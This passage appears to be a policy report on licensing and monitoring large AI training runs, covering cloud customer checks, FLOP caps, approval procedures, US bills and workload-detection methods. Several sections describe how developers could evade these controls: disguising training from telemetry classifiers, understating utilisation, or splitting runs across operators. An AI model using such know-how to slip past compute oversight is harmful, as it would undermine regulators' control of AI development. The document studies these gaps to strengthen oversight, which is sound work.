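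| Scheme | What triggers it | Customers covered | Main duty on the operator | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Total operations | All above the threshold | Verify, keep records, report high-risk customers | Proposal by researchers |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Foreign account; extra reports for large AI training | Foreign | Identify customers, oversee resellers, certify yearly | Never final |
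| BIS rule (2026) | Computing speed above 12 million TPP | Companies tied to listed states | Know the customer and its clients, obtain a licence | In force |

Egan and Heim's design is the best starting point for a run cap, because it counts total computation and does not depend on nationality. A system of licensed facilities could also adopt the 2026 rule's useful presumption against firms that won't answer, without adopting the rest of the rule. Even with both, private firms would still do most of the checking.

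### How well private firms check customers

The best controlled evidence on whether firms check who their customers are comes from firms that set up other companies. Under international standards, these firms should identify the people behind each company they form, because criminals use anonymous shell companies to hide money. In their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help forming a company.

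The researchers randomly assigned which version of the email each firm received. Some emails came from customers who looked harmless, and others from customers whose nationality or line of work suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international standards, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, differences in the replies probably come from the wording of the request rather than the kind of firm that received it.

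Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to comply, and offering extra money made them noticeably less likely to ask for certified documents.

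Some firms that never replied may have been refusing quietly, so the share of replies probably overstates how easily a suspicious customer would succeed. The emails also can't show what a firm would have demanded before completing the sale. Still, nearly half of the firms willing to do business failed at the first step of checking who the customer was.

When customers can shop around, the weakest operator matters more than the average one. If operators were as careless as the firms in the experiment, a customer who got replies from three of them would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that skipped proper identification (1 − 0.52³). Even if 95% of operators checked properly, a customer who tried ten would have a 40% chance of finding one that didn't. These figures assume that operators act independently. A shared register of refusals would lower them, because each operator could see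 whether others had already refused the customer.

Cloud firms are in some ways better placed to check their customers than the firms in the experiment. Forming a shell company costs little and takes a few emails, while renting thousands of H100s means a long contract, large payments and regular contact with engineers. A few very large companies own most of the chips, and each has a reputation and an export business to lose. Smaller operators are more like the firms in the experiment, especially those with idle chips and loans to repay, which would be tempted by a customer offering to pay extra for discretion.

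Better checks by cloud firms would not get rid of anonymous shell companies, which are the underlying problem. A customer who already has one can give an honest cloud firm real registration papers. A firm that only collects documents would accept the customer. To find out who is behind the company, the firm would have to trace who funds and manages it.

The finding about the standards suggests that a regulator shouldn't expect much from publishing guidance. The regulator could instead repeat the experiment on its own licensees, sending in fictitious customers with hidden owners and recording who asks the right questions. If operators failed 10% of the time, 50 attempts a year across the industry would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Operators could not tell these attempts from real orders, so they would have a reason to check everyone properly. The regulator could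 also verify customers itself and issue a certificate that any operator could accept, which would be practical if only a few hundred developers a year needed large runs. The operator would then only have to confirm that the customer is the one on the certificate.

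## Getting a training run approved before it starts

Once the operator knows who the customer is, it has to decide whether the customer's job may start. Under prior approval, the customer submits an application describing the planned run, and the operator withholds the chips until someone approves the application. No government seems to run such a procedure for commercial AI training, so its details have to come from published proposals and from licensing in other industries.

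### What the application contains

The developer that wants 10,000 H100s for 60 days would state the planned computation in FLOP and the figures behind it: the type and number of chips, the number format, the expected utilisation, the dates and every site involved. The operator can recalculate the total from its own booking. It can't confirm the utilisation in advance, and a developer could underestimate it to make the run look smaller, so the operator should compare the estimate with the developer's earlier jobs.

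The application would also list the earlier runs that the new one builds on. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wants to continue training it with the same amount again. The new job looks modest on its own, but the resulting model will have been trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The list should also include any models that write or grade the training data, and any bookings for the same model with other operators.

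A statement of purpose says what the model is for, what data it will learn from and who will receive the weights, so a reviewer can notice when the parts don't match. A weather forecasting model, for example, doesn't need a large collection of computer code.

Belfield proposes that developers submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants. The developer would describe the abilities and risks it expects, its protections against theft, and the tests it plans, and independent assessors could review all this. Belfield expects little extra work, because developers already do a great deal of planning and internal checking before a large run. That is convincing for the security and testing plans, which the developer needs anyway. Forecasting abilities is harder, because a developer can test its previous model and train small versions of the new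 one, but the full-size model may do things the small ones couldn't. The forecast is therefore more useful for choosing which tests to run during training than as proof that the run is safe.

An approval should limit a run's FLOP rather than its days. If the developer's software keeps the chips 60% busy instead of 50%, the 60 days yield 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth more than the developer asked for, so it would have to stop early or apply again. The approval should also expire if the run doesn't start within a few months, because the safety evidence will have aged.

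### Who decides

An operator applying a fixed cap needs only arithmetic, so it can answer the same day without reading the developer's plans, and two honest operators will give the same answer. But the operator loses money when it refuses a run. At 2025 prices, with the chips' cost spread over five years, 10,000 H100s lose about $10 million in value over 60 days, which the operator would have to recover from other customers. A fixed cap also treats a very large weather model the same as a general-purpose chatbot of the same size.

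A regulator using judgement can tell the two apart, and can refuse a smaller run that worries it. In Belfield's version, the developer must satisfy the regulator that the risks are low before the run can start. Such a review takes time and expertise. US law gives the aviation regulator up to 180 days to decide on a rocket launch licence, and a similar wait would be long in a field where methods change within months.

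Judgement also invites political pressure. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column against a US bill to license advanced AI, warns that an agency deciding which systems may proceed could become politicised. The worry is reasonable, since a government might favour a developer that supports it or one whose models its army wants. Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals to a court would reduce the danger but not remove it.

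The more applications regulators receive, the less judgement they can apply to each. At 50% utilisation, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP an hour. If 1% of that went into runs of 10²³ FLOP, which need approval under the MIRI draft, regulators would receive more than 30,000 applications a year. Belfield considers only the very largest runs, and expects five to ten companies to carry out one or two each a year. That makes at most 20 applications a year, few enough for a specialist team to read each one closely.

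Having the operator decide first and the regulator second keeps most of the advantages of each. The operator applies the cap, then forwards the runs that need consent to the regulator with its calculation attached. Because the regulator can't waive the cap, a minister has less to gain by pressing the regulator over one prestigious project.

Under this arrangement, an operator may be careless because the regulator will look again, while the regulator assumes that the operator's figures are right. The operator could sign for the size of the run and the identity of the customer, and the regulator for the safety evidence, so that investigators can later tell who failed. If the regulator misses its deadline, the run should still wait, because otherwise an overloaded office would approve the most difficult applications by default. But the developer would then need a quick way to ask a court for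 a decision, since an understaffed office could otherwise block every run by doing nothing.

### Approval, prohibition and notification

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴. The 10,000 H100s in the example would pass the lower threshold after 33 minutes and the upper one after 2.3 days. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting them too high would do enormous harm. The parties could change both thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement took effect.

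The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission, but not to get its approval, when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer planning the 60-day run knows this from the start, so it has to notify early, but it may begin training without waiting for an answer.

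Notification brings further duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. These powers give the Commission some control over what people can use in Europe, but they don't let it decide whether the training happens. A developer that never offers the model in Europe may not have to notify the Commission.

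### Why the 60-day request fails

Suppose a country caps runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's 10,000 H100s perform 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 50% utilisation, so they reach the cap after:

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁸) = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

The 60-day request comes to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operator refuses it without needing to consider the safety evidence. The developer could cut the run to 23 days, or keep the 60 days and use about 3,850 chips. Both options allow the same amount of training.

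An operator that counted every booked hour as if the hardware ran at full speed would cut the run to under 12 days, half of what the law allows. Approving a budget in FLOP and measuring what the job uses would avoid this, if the measurement is reliable.

### What counts towards the total

Suppose the developer applies again, this time for 20 days. The main training now takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the cap. But a modern model also needs computation beyond main training, and approval depends on how much of it counts toward the cap under the law. The figures below for this additional work are illustrative.

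| Work counted | FLOP added | Running total | Under 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, 20 days | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the parameters | 3 × 10²³ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating the attempts | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Synthetic data for a fifth of the training text | 6 × 10²³ | 1.07 × 10²⁵ | No |
| A first attempt, abandoned after three days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
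| Starting from an existing model of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

The table assumes that generating attempts takes four times as much computation as adjusting the parameters, the ratio in INTELLECT-2. A law that counted only the adjustments would miss most of the computation used in reinforcement learning and would not require approval for this run.

Synthetic data is text that another model writes for the new one to learn from. Training uses six operations per parameter on each token. About two of these go into running the model forwards, and generating a token also takes roughly two. If both models are the same size, writing a fifth of the training text therefore takes one fifteenth as much computation as the main training. If the developer keeps only one text in ten, it has to generate ten times as much, and the computation rises in proportion.

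A workable rule would count all the computation that shaped the final weights, wherever and whenever it took place. This would include both parts of reinforcement learning, the synthetic text that the developer or its contractors generated for the run, including discarded text, and all the computation used on an earlier model that the run starts from. Machine-written text the developer finds on the public internet would count as zero, because nobody can trace how it was made.

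When chips break during a long run, the developer restarts from the last saved copy and loses a few hours of work. The operator should count those hours toward the run's total, since they are hard to separate from the rest of the booking. An attempt that the developer abandons completely could be left out, but only if the developer deletes the weights and starts afresh. Otherwise the developer could call any finished stage a failure, leave it out of the total, and continue training from its weights.

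Under this rule, the 20-day run comes to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP and narrowly fails. The developer could get it approved by cutting the main training to about 18 days.

Counting the compute used to train an earlier model creates a problem when that model is already over the cap. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP its owner could not legally correct even a small fault by further training. Scher and colleagues' separate limit for further training of older models solves this, and a higher cap would need a similar rule.

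The rule would still miss distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a much larger one and picks up some of its ability. Of the larger model's computation, only the part used to generate those answers would count. Counting all of the larger model's training would close the gap, but it would push many modest commercial models over the cap. It would probably be better to leave that training out of the total but require the developer to name the larger model in the application, so that a regulator can ask about it.

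### Compute as a weakening measure of ability

Counting a training run's computation accurately is of little use if the total is no longer a good guide to how capable the model is. Belfield assumes that more computation will keep producing better models, as it has for a decade, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given score on language tests halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, close to the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use. Over three years, the central estimate implies a 23-fold reduction in the computation needed, but the range runs from sixfold to nearly 150-fold. A regulator therefore can't know in advance how fast a fixed cap will lose its effect.

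Developers have also changed where they spend computation. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and was more capable. OpenAI had apparently gained more from extra reinforcement learning than it would have from a larger first stage of training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would grow to need very large amounts of computation too. But during such a shift, a rule based on FLOP can rank a less capable model above a more capable one.

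Counting the computation used for reinforcement learning would solve part of this problem, because the regulator would at least see the total growing. The regulator would still underestimate the model's capabilities if a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves the model more than a FLOP of ordinary training.

Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with, because it adds ability without further training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts, and its user can recognise a correct answer. With 22 independent attempts, the user succeeds about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller, but a cap on training doesn't restrict it. Limiting how many chips one customer may rent would restrict this gain somewhat, but would also constrain many ordinary users.

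#### Lowering the cap over time

One response is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. The table starts with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and divides it by three every year. This keeps the capability of the strongest legal model roughly constant if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100s | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 23 days | 40 years |
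| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 13 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 21 hours | 18 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2 hours | 2 months |

After five years, an owner with 16 unlicensed chips could reach the cap in two months, so the holding limit would have to fall as well. Lowering the cap would therefore gain several years but not solve the problem permanently. It is also politically difficult, because each reduction outlaws runs that were legal the year before. An automatic yearly reduction, which a governing body could vote to suspend, would be less prone to delay than a system that needs a new decision each time.

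Belfield wants and expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it covers only the few largest systems and spares everyone else the paperwork. A rising threshold makes sense for examining the newest models, whose abilities nobody has seen before. It would not keep people from building models above a certain level of ability, because that level gets cheaper to reach every year. A law could use both, with a rising threshold for detailed review and a falling one for basic registration.

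#### Adding capability triggers

The other reply is to add tests of what models can do. The results come too late to inform the decision to train the first model with a dangerous ability, but they can inform decisions about later training. If a developer's latest model helped testers design a biological weapon, the developer would need approval for any further training of that model, however small, and for training its next one. This closes part of the gap left by distillation and fine-tuning, which need little computation.

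Tests during the run would also help. Belfield suggests independent evaluations throughout training, and a regulator could approve the whole computing budget on condition that the developer pauses for them, perhaps after using each tenth of it. Testers can still miss an ability, particularly one that appears only with better prompting or more computation when the model is used. Triggers and caps therefore guard against different failures, and a regulator would benefit from having both.

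### Bills in the US Congress

The US bill closest to a permit system is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

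According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the secretary in charge of the department could define "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology changed, which suggests that 10²⁵ is a starting figure. AI companies would also have to give the secretary complete access to their computer systems and data centres. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that finished models would need approval before deployment and that the department could order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet.

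In these accounts, the department approves the company and later the finished model, so a chartered company might be able to start a very large run without separate approval. The department could close this gap by making prior approval of such runs a condition of every charter, and its access to data centres would help it enforce the condition.

The bill also bans superintelligence outright, but its definition has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from the bill's introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by requiring a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions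 also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

An official reviewing an application could not apply either definition before training, so the bill also needs a compute threshold. It adds triggers for particular abilities. In the release, Casar says the bill would immediately halt work on abilities such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of human researchers.

Other bills leave the decision to train with the developer. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could stop a run in progress, but officials would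 rarely have evidence of such a risk from a model that doesn't exist yet.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Crowell & Moring also mention a bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable successors) until federal safeguards exist. The ban would depend on a model's capabilities, with no compute threshold, so a developer might not know that its training run was illegal until it had tested the model.

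Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft bill that would control the release of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

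Blocking a model's release protects the public from the product but leaves the trained model on the developer's servers, where thieves could copy it and staff could use it for further AI research. The FRONTIER Act addresses the second problem better than the Senate draft because it mentions internal use.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, sets a higher threshold. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and allows for another definition. The 10,000 H100s would need 231 days to reach this threshold. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the bill would have the Department of Energy offer standardised and classified tests of the systems it covers.

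| Rule | Trigger | What it requires | Prior approval of a run? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Yes | Researchers' proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No | In force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, adjustable | Pause, then a company charter and approval before deployment | Only if charters require it | In committee |
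| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Government testing | No | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Compliance with an emergency order | No | Under revision |
| Senate draft | Most advanced abilities | Safe design; possible block on release | No | Under negotiation |

These bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Wilkins thinks moderate Democrats may not support the Sanders-Casar bill.

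The FRONTIER Act looks more likely to advance. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte, its Republican co-author, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Such an audit could give the government much of the information that a training application would contain, but the developer would still decide when to start training.

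## Checking a running job against its approval

An approval states what a job is for and how much computation it may use. Once the job starts, the operator has to check both, preferably without reading the customer's code or data. Cloud firms generally promise not to look at those unless the law compels them or the machines need attention. But every training run uses chips, draws power and sends traffic between machines, and the operator can measure all three from outside the job.

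### What the operator can see

To bill customers and find faults, operators already record most of the useful signals, according to Heim and colleagues, who held six interviews with large and small cloud firms.

| Signal | What it shows | Does the operator already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated and hours billed | The most computation the customer could have used | Yes, and the customer can hardly alter it |
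| Power drawn | Whether the chips are working, and how steadily | Yes |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Whether the job serves outside users or works with another site | Yes |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | How hard the chips are working | Some operators do, and the tools exist |
| Code, data and settings | What the job is computing | No |

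A large training run differs from most other work in its chip use, network traffic and power demand. Heim and colleagues expect it to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect power networks, describes training as holding thousands of chips near full power for days or months. At times many of the chips idle together, and the site's power demand drops within seconds towards 20–25% of its peak. The power used for inference varies randomly with users' requests.

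### Measuring the computation

The number of chips a customer has booked, and for how long, limits the computation any of its jobs can have used. If the whole account could not have reached the cap, no job in it did. At full speed, 500 H100s would need about 230 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so an operator enforcing that cap has no reason to look closely at a customer with only that many chips during that time.

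For larger customers, the booking is too imprecise because the total computation depends on how hard the chips worked. Counters inside the chips give a much better estimate, because they record how many instructions the chips have executed and how much data has passed through memory. This estimate is still an upper limit on the training computation, since some of the operations may be unrelated to training the model. A customer who thinks the count is too high could submit records of the other work.

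An electricity meter is a poor substitute for the counters, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the kind of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well power readings can limit estimates of undeclared work, using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector with only a power reading could not rule out undeclared work equal to the machine's full capacity over that period. The uncertainty fell to about 6% of capacity when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and restrict how the chips operated.

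If the same figure held for H100s, 6% of the compute at a site with 10,000 chips would be 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days. That is tolerable under a cap of 10²⁵, but it exceeds the MIRI draft's limit for a single run.

### Telling training from other work

The operator mostly needs to know the size of a declared training run, but if a customer has declared inference or a physics simulation, the operator also needs to know whether that is true. Heim and colleagues describe earlier programs that learned to recognise ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy from chip activity on an MIT supercomputer. They doubt that the result carries over to commercial sites, where hardware and software vary much more.

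A newer study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), covers more hardware. It recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Nine built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, were read once a second. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, sorted 30-second stretches of these readings into training and everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of the non-training work for training.

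To test whether the program would recognise training on unfamiliar hardware, it was taught on eight chip models and tested on the ninth, with each model left out in turn. It scored 100% on eight of the left-out models and above 99% on the other. A program taught on a single consumer card did much worse, often getting fewer than half of its answers right on data-centre chips. A regulator that wanted a single program for all sites would therefore have to collect recordings from many kinds of chip.

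The accuracy depends on the customer being honest. Some of the 1,404 runs were training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised, and the program caught only 43–87% of the hardest disguises it had not seen before. They tested it only on machines with up to eight data-centre chips. Jobs spread over several chips were easier to recognise than jobs on one, which is encouraging for large runs, but nobody seems to have published a test on a cluster of thousands.

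The operator controls the software that reports built-in measurements. That is fine when an operator checks a customer, but a regulator worried about operators falsifying their own records would want its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their program told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not used to build it. Training stood out most at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters, which never happens in inference. They used a single chip, so their program may not work on other hardware.

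#### Mixed workloads

Most of these recordings contain one kind of work at a time, while a real chip may switch between several. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 for 23.4 hours and trained a program only on the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. On the test day, the chip ran 188 bursts of training during declared inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

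This method depends on the quality of the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. Other faults in the recording made the program miss training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording and afterwards run a job they know is training to see whether the alarm sounds, although this test will not reveal every fault.

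If 10,000 chips each had a probe with the same rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, the site would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large run uses thousands of chips at once, so the operator could ignore an alarm unless many chips raised it together.

A single meter on the site's power supply would need far less equipment. Training alternates between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the whole site's power rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that looks for this rhythm in five-minute stretches of readings. The program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of stretches without a large run, and it needed only two meter readings a second.

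The evidence for the site meter is weaker than for the probes, because Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of their data. The program also detects a rhythm that some lawful jobs share, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model. Where a site is allowed to run small training jobs, the meter can't tell how large each one is. The meter could help confirm that a site declared as inference-only is doing no large-scale training, but it would not show whether an approved run has kept to its budget.

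### False alarms and prohibited jobs

Prohibited jobs are likely to be rare, so even an accurate test will flag more lawful jobs than prohibited ones. Suppose operators run 10,000 large jobs a year, five of them are prohibited, and the test catches all five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,995 lawful jobs, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in 21 is correct.

| Lawful jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | Share of flags that are real |
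|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1% |
| 3% | 300 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% |

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high because of the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

The table gives errors per job, but the experiments measured them per recording. A site that makes a recording every five minutes has 288 a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would flag a lawful site almost three times a day. The program therefore has to assess the recordings together over time. Kimpson and colleagues built a program that does this, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. They designed it so that longer monitoring would not raise the error rate.

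A flag should therefore start an inquiry. If a second, independent check cleared 99% of the lawful jobs, about one lawful job a year would remain under suspicion alongside the five prohibited ones. If each inquiry took one analyst two weeks, 105 flags a year would occupy only about five people.

### The second check

#### Records from the customer

The easiest check is to ask the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators collect a declaration before a large job starts, compare it with the automatic classification, and investigate further if the two differ or the classification is uncertain.

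Suppose a customer has booked 10,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap for a single training run is 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer says it trained five separate models with 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. It can hand over logs showing which 2,000 chips trained each model and when, and the operator can compare them with its own traffic records. Constant traffic between the five groups of chips would contradict the customer's account. A lack of traffic would support the account without proving it, because some methods can train one model across groups that rarely exchange data.

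#### Re-running part of the training

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023. While a model trains, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of its parameters, and the developer records the data and settings used between snapshots. An inspector later picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the snapshot saved at the end of that interval. The two should agree closely, though perhaps not exactly, because chips can round the same sum slightly differently.

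The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the training run. If the record has 1,000 intervals and a tenth of them are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval (1 − 0.9²⁹). For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating those 29 intervals takes 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would perform in under a week.

Re-running a job shows that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore combines re-running with accounting for the remaining chip-hours. If verified jobs explained all but 300,000 of a month's chip-hours at a site with 10,000 H100s, the chips could have performed at most about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in the unexplained hours, assuming 50% utilisation. That is roughly a twentieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap.

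The main obstacle to re-running is finding a site that both sides trust not to leak the snapshots and data the developer must give the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as very difficult. Within one country, a regulator could run the site, but developers would still have to hand over their most valuable files. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include re-running, while seven include on-site inspectors.

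#### Confidential computing

Some chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which lets them run a program in a protected area that the operator can't read. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and the customer can show that statement to the operator or regulator. A customer might use this to prove how much computation a run used, or that the model passed a certain test, without revealing its code or data.

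The signed statement is useful only if someone both sides trust has examined the program and confirmed that it counts accurately. Heim and colleagues, writing in 2024, also note that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and that researchers had worked less on auditing training than on auditing finished models. Doubts about whether current chips can protect their keys against a well-resourced state apply here too, but they matter less for ordinary commercial customers.

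### Readiness and cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, sorts checks like these into six largely independent layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself once complete, so a weakness in one need not undermine the others. The table summarises what each layer would do and the obstacles it faces.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is | Main costs and difficulties |
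|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Keep a protected log of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain | New designs that every party trusts; replacing insecure chips |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs development | Building and vetting the taps; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
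| Analogue sensors | Measure power or similar signals, and compare them with declared work that inspectors partly re-run | Needs development | Making and fitting sensors; trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Nearly ready | Depends on how well people lie |
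| National intelligence | Collect evidence by spying | In use for other purposes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The power experiments belong to the analogue-sensor layer. They all came out after the working paper and show real progress, but only on single chips, small machines and simulated sites. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until much more research is done.

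They have in mind a state determined to conceal a violation. A national regulator dealing with commercial customers has an easier task, because the operator controls the machines and the customer can't alter the bills. The regulator could begin with the operators' existing records, random audits and a whistleblower programme, and add sensors as they improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that, for states, physical inspections can often stand in for technology that doesn't exist yet.

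### Stopping a job at its limit

Heim and colleagues suggest pausing a run once it has used all the computation its approval allows. Operators can already slow down or cut off any customer, so enforcing this limit needs no new technology. Chips that block large jobs are another possible control.

A run approved for 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s uses about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day at 50% utilisation, or 4% of the total, so an operator that checked once a day could exceed the limit by up to 4%. Hourly checks would cut that to 0.2%. Errors in the count matter more. If the true total could be 10% higher than the operator's figure, the operator has to pause the run when its count reaches 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be sure of staying under the limit.

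A pause does the developer little harm if it comes with a warning, because training can resume from the last saved copy of the model. A warning at 90% of the budget would arrive about two days before the limit, which is enough time to bring the run to an orderly end but probably not to win approval for more computation. Developers who expect to need more would have to apply earlier.

If the operator can't establish whether a job is within its approval, it can switch the chips off as a last resort. This works however poor the monitoring is, but false alarms are expensive. If they shut down 100 lawful jobs a year for a week each, and each job used 10,000 H100s, the waste would be about $120 million at 2025 prices, with the chips' cost spread over five years. The operator should therefore do the quicker checks first and switch off the chips only if serious doubt remains.

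### One customer at several operators

An operator can measure only the work on its own chips, so it would miss a run that a customer had split between several operators to keep each part under the cap. A shared register would catch this. Each operator would enter the customer's verified identity, the number of chips, the dates and the computation used, and the register would add up the computation for each customer.

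The compute total may not reach the cap until the model is nearly finished, so Heim and colleagues want operators to also report the computing speed available to each customer. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days takes about 2,600 H100s at 50% utilisation. The register could list every customer with more than 260 chips, a tenth of that number, and alert the regulator when a customer's combined chips pass 2,600.

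Operators would also need common rules on utilisation and number format, or the sum would mean little.

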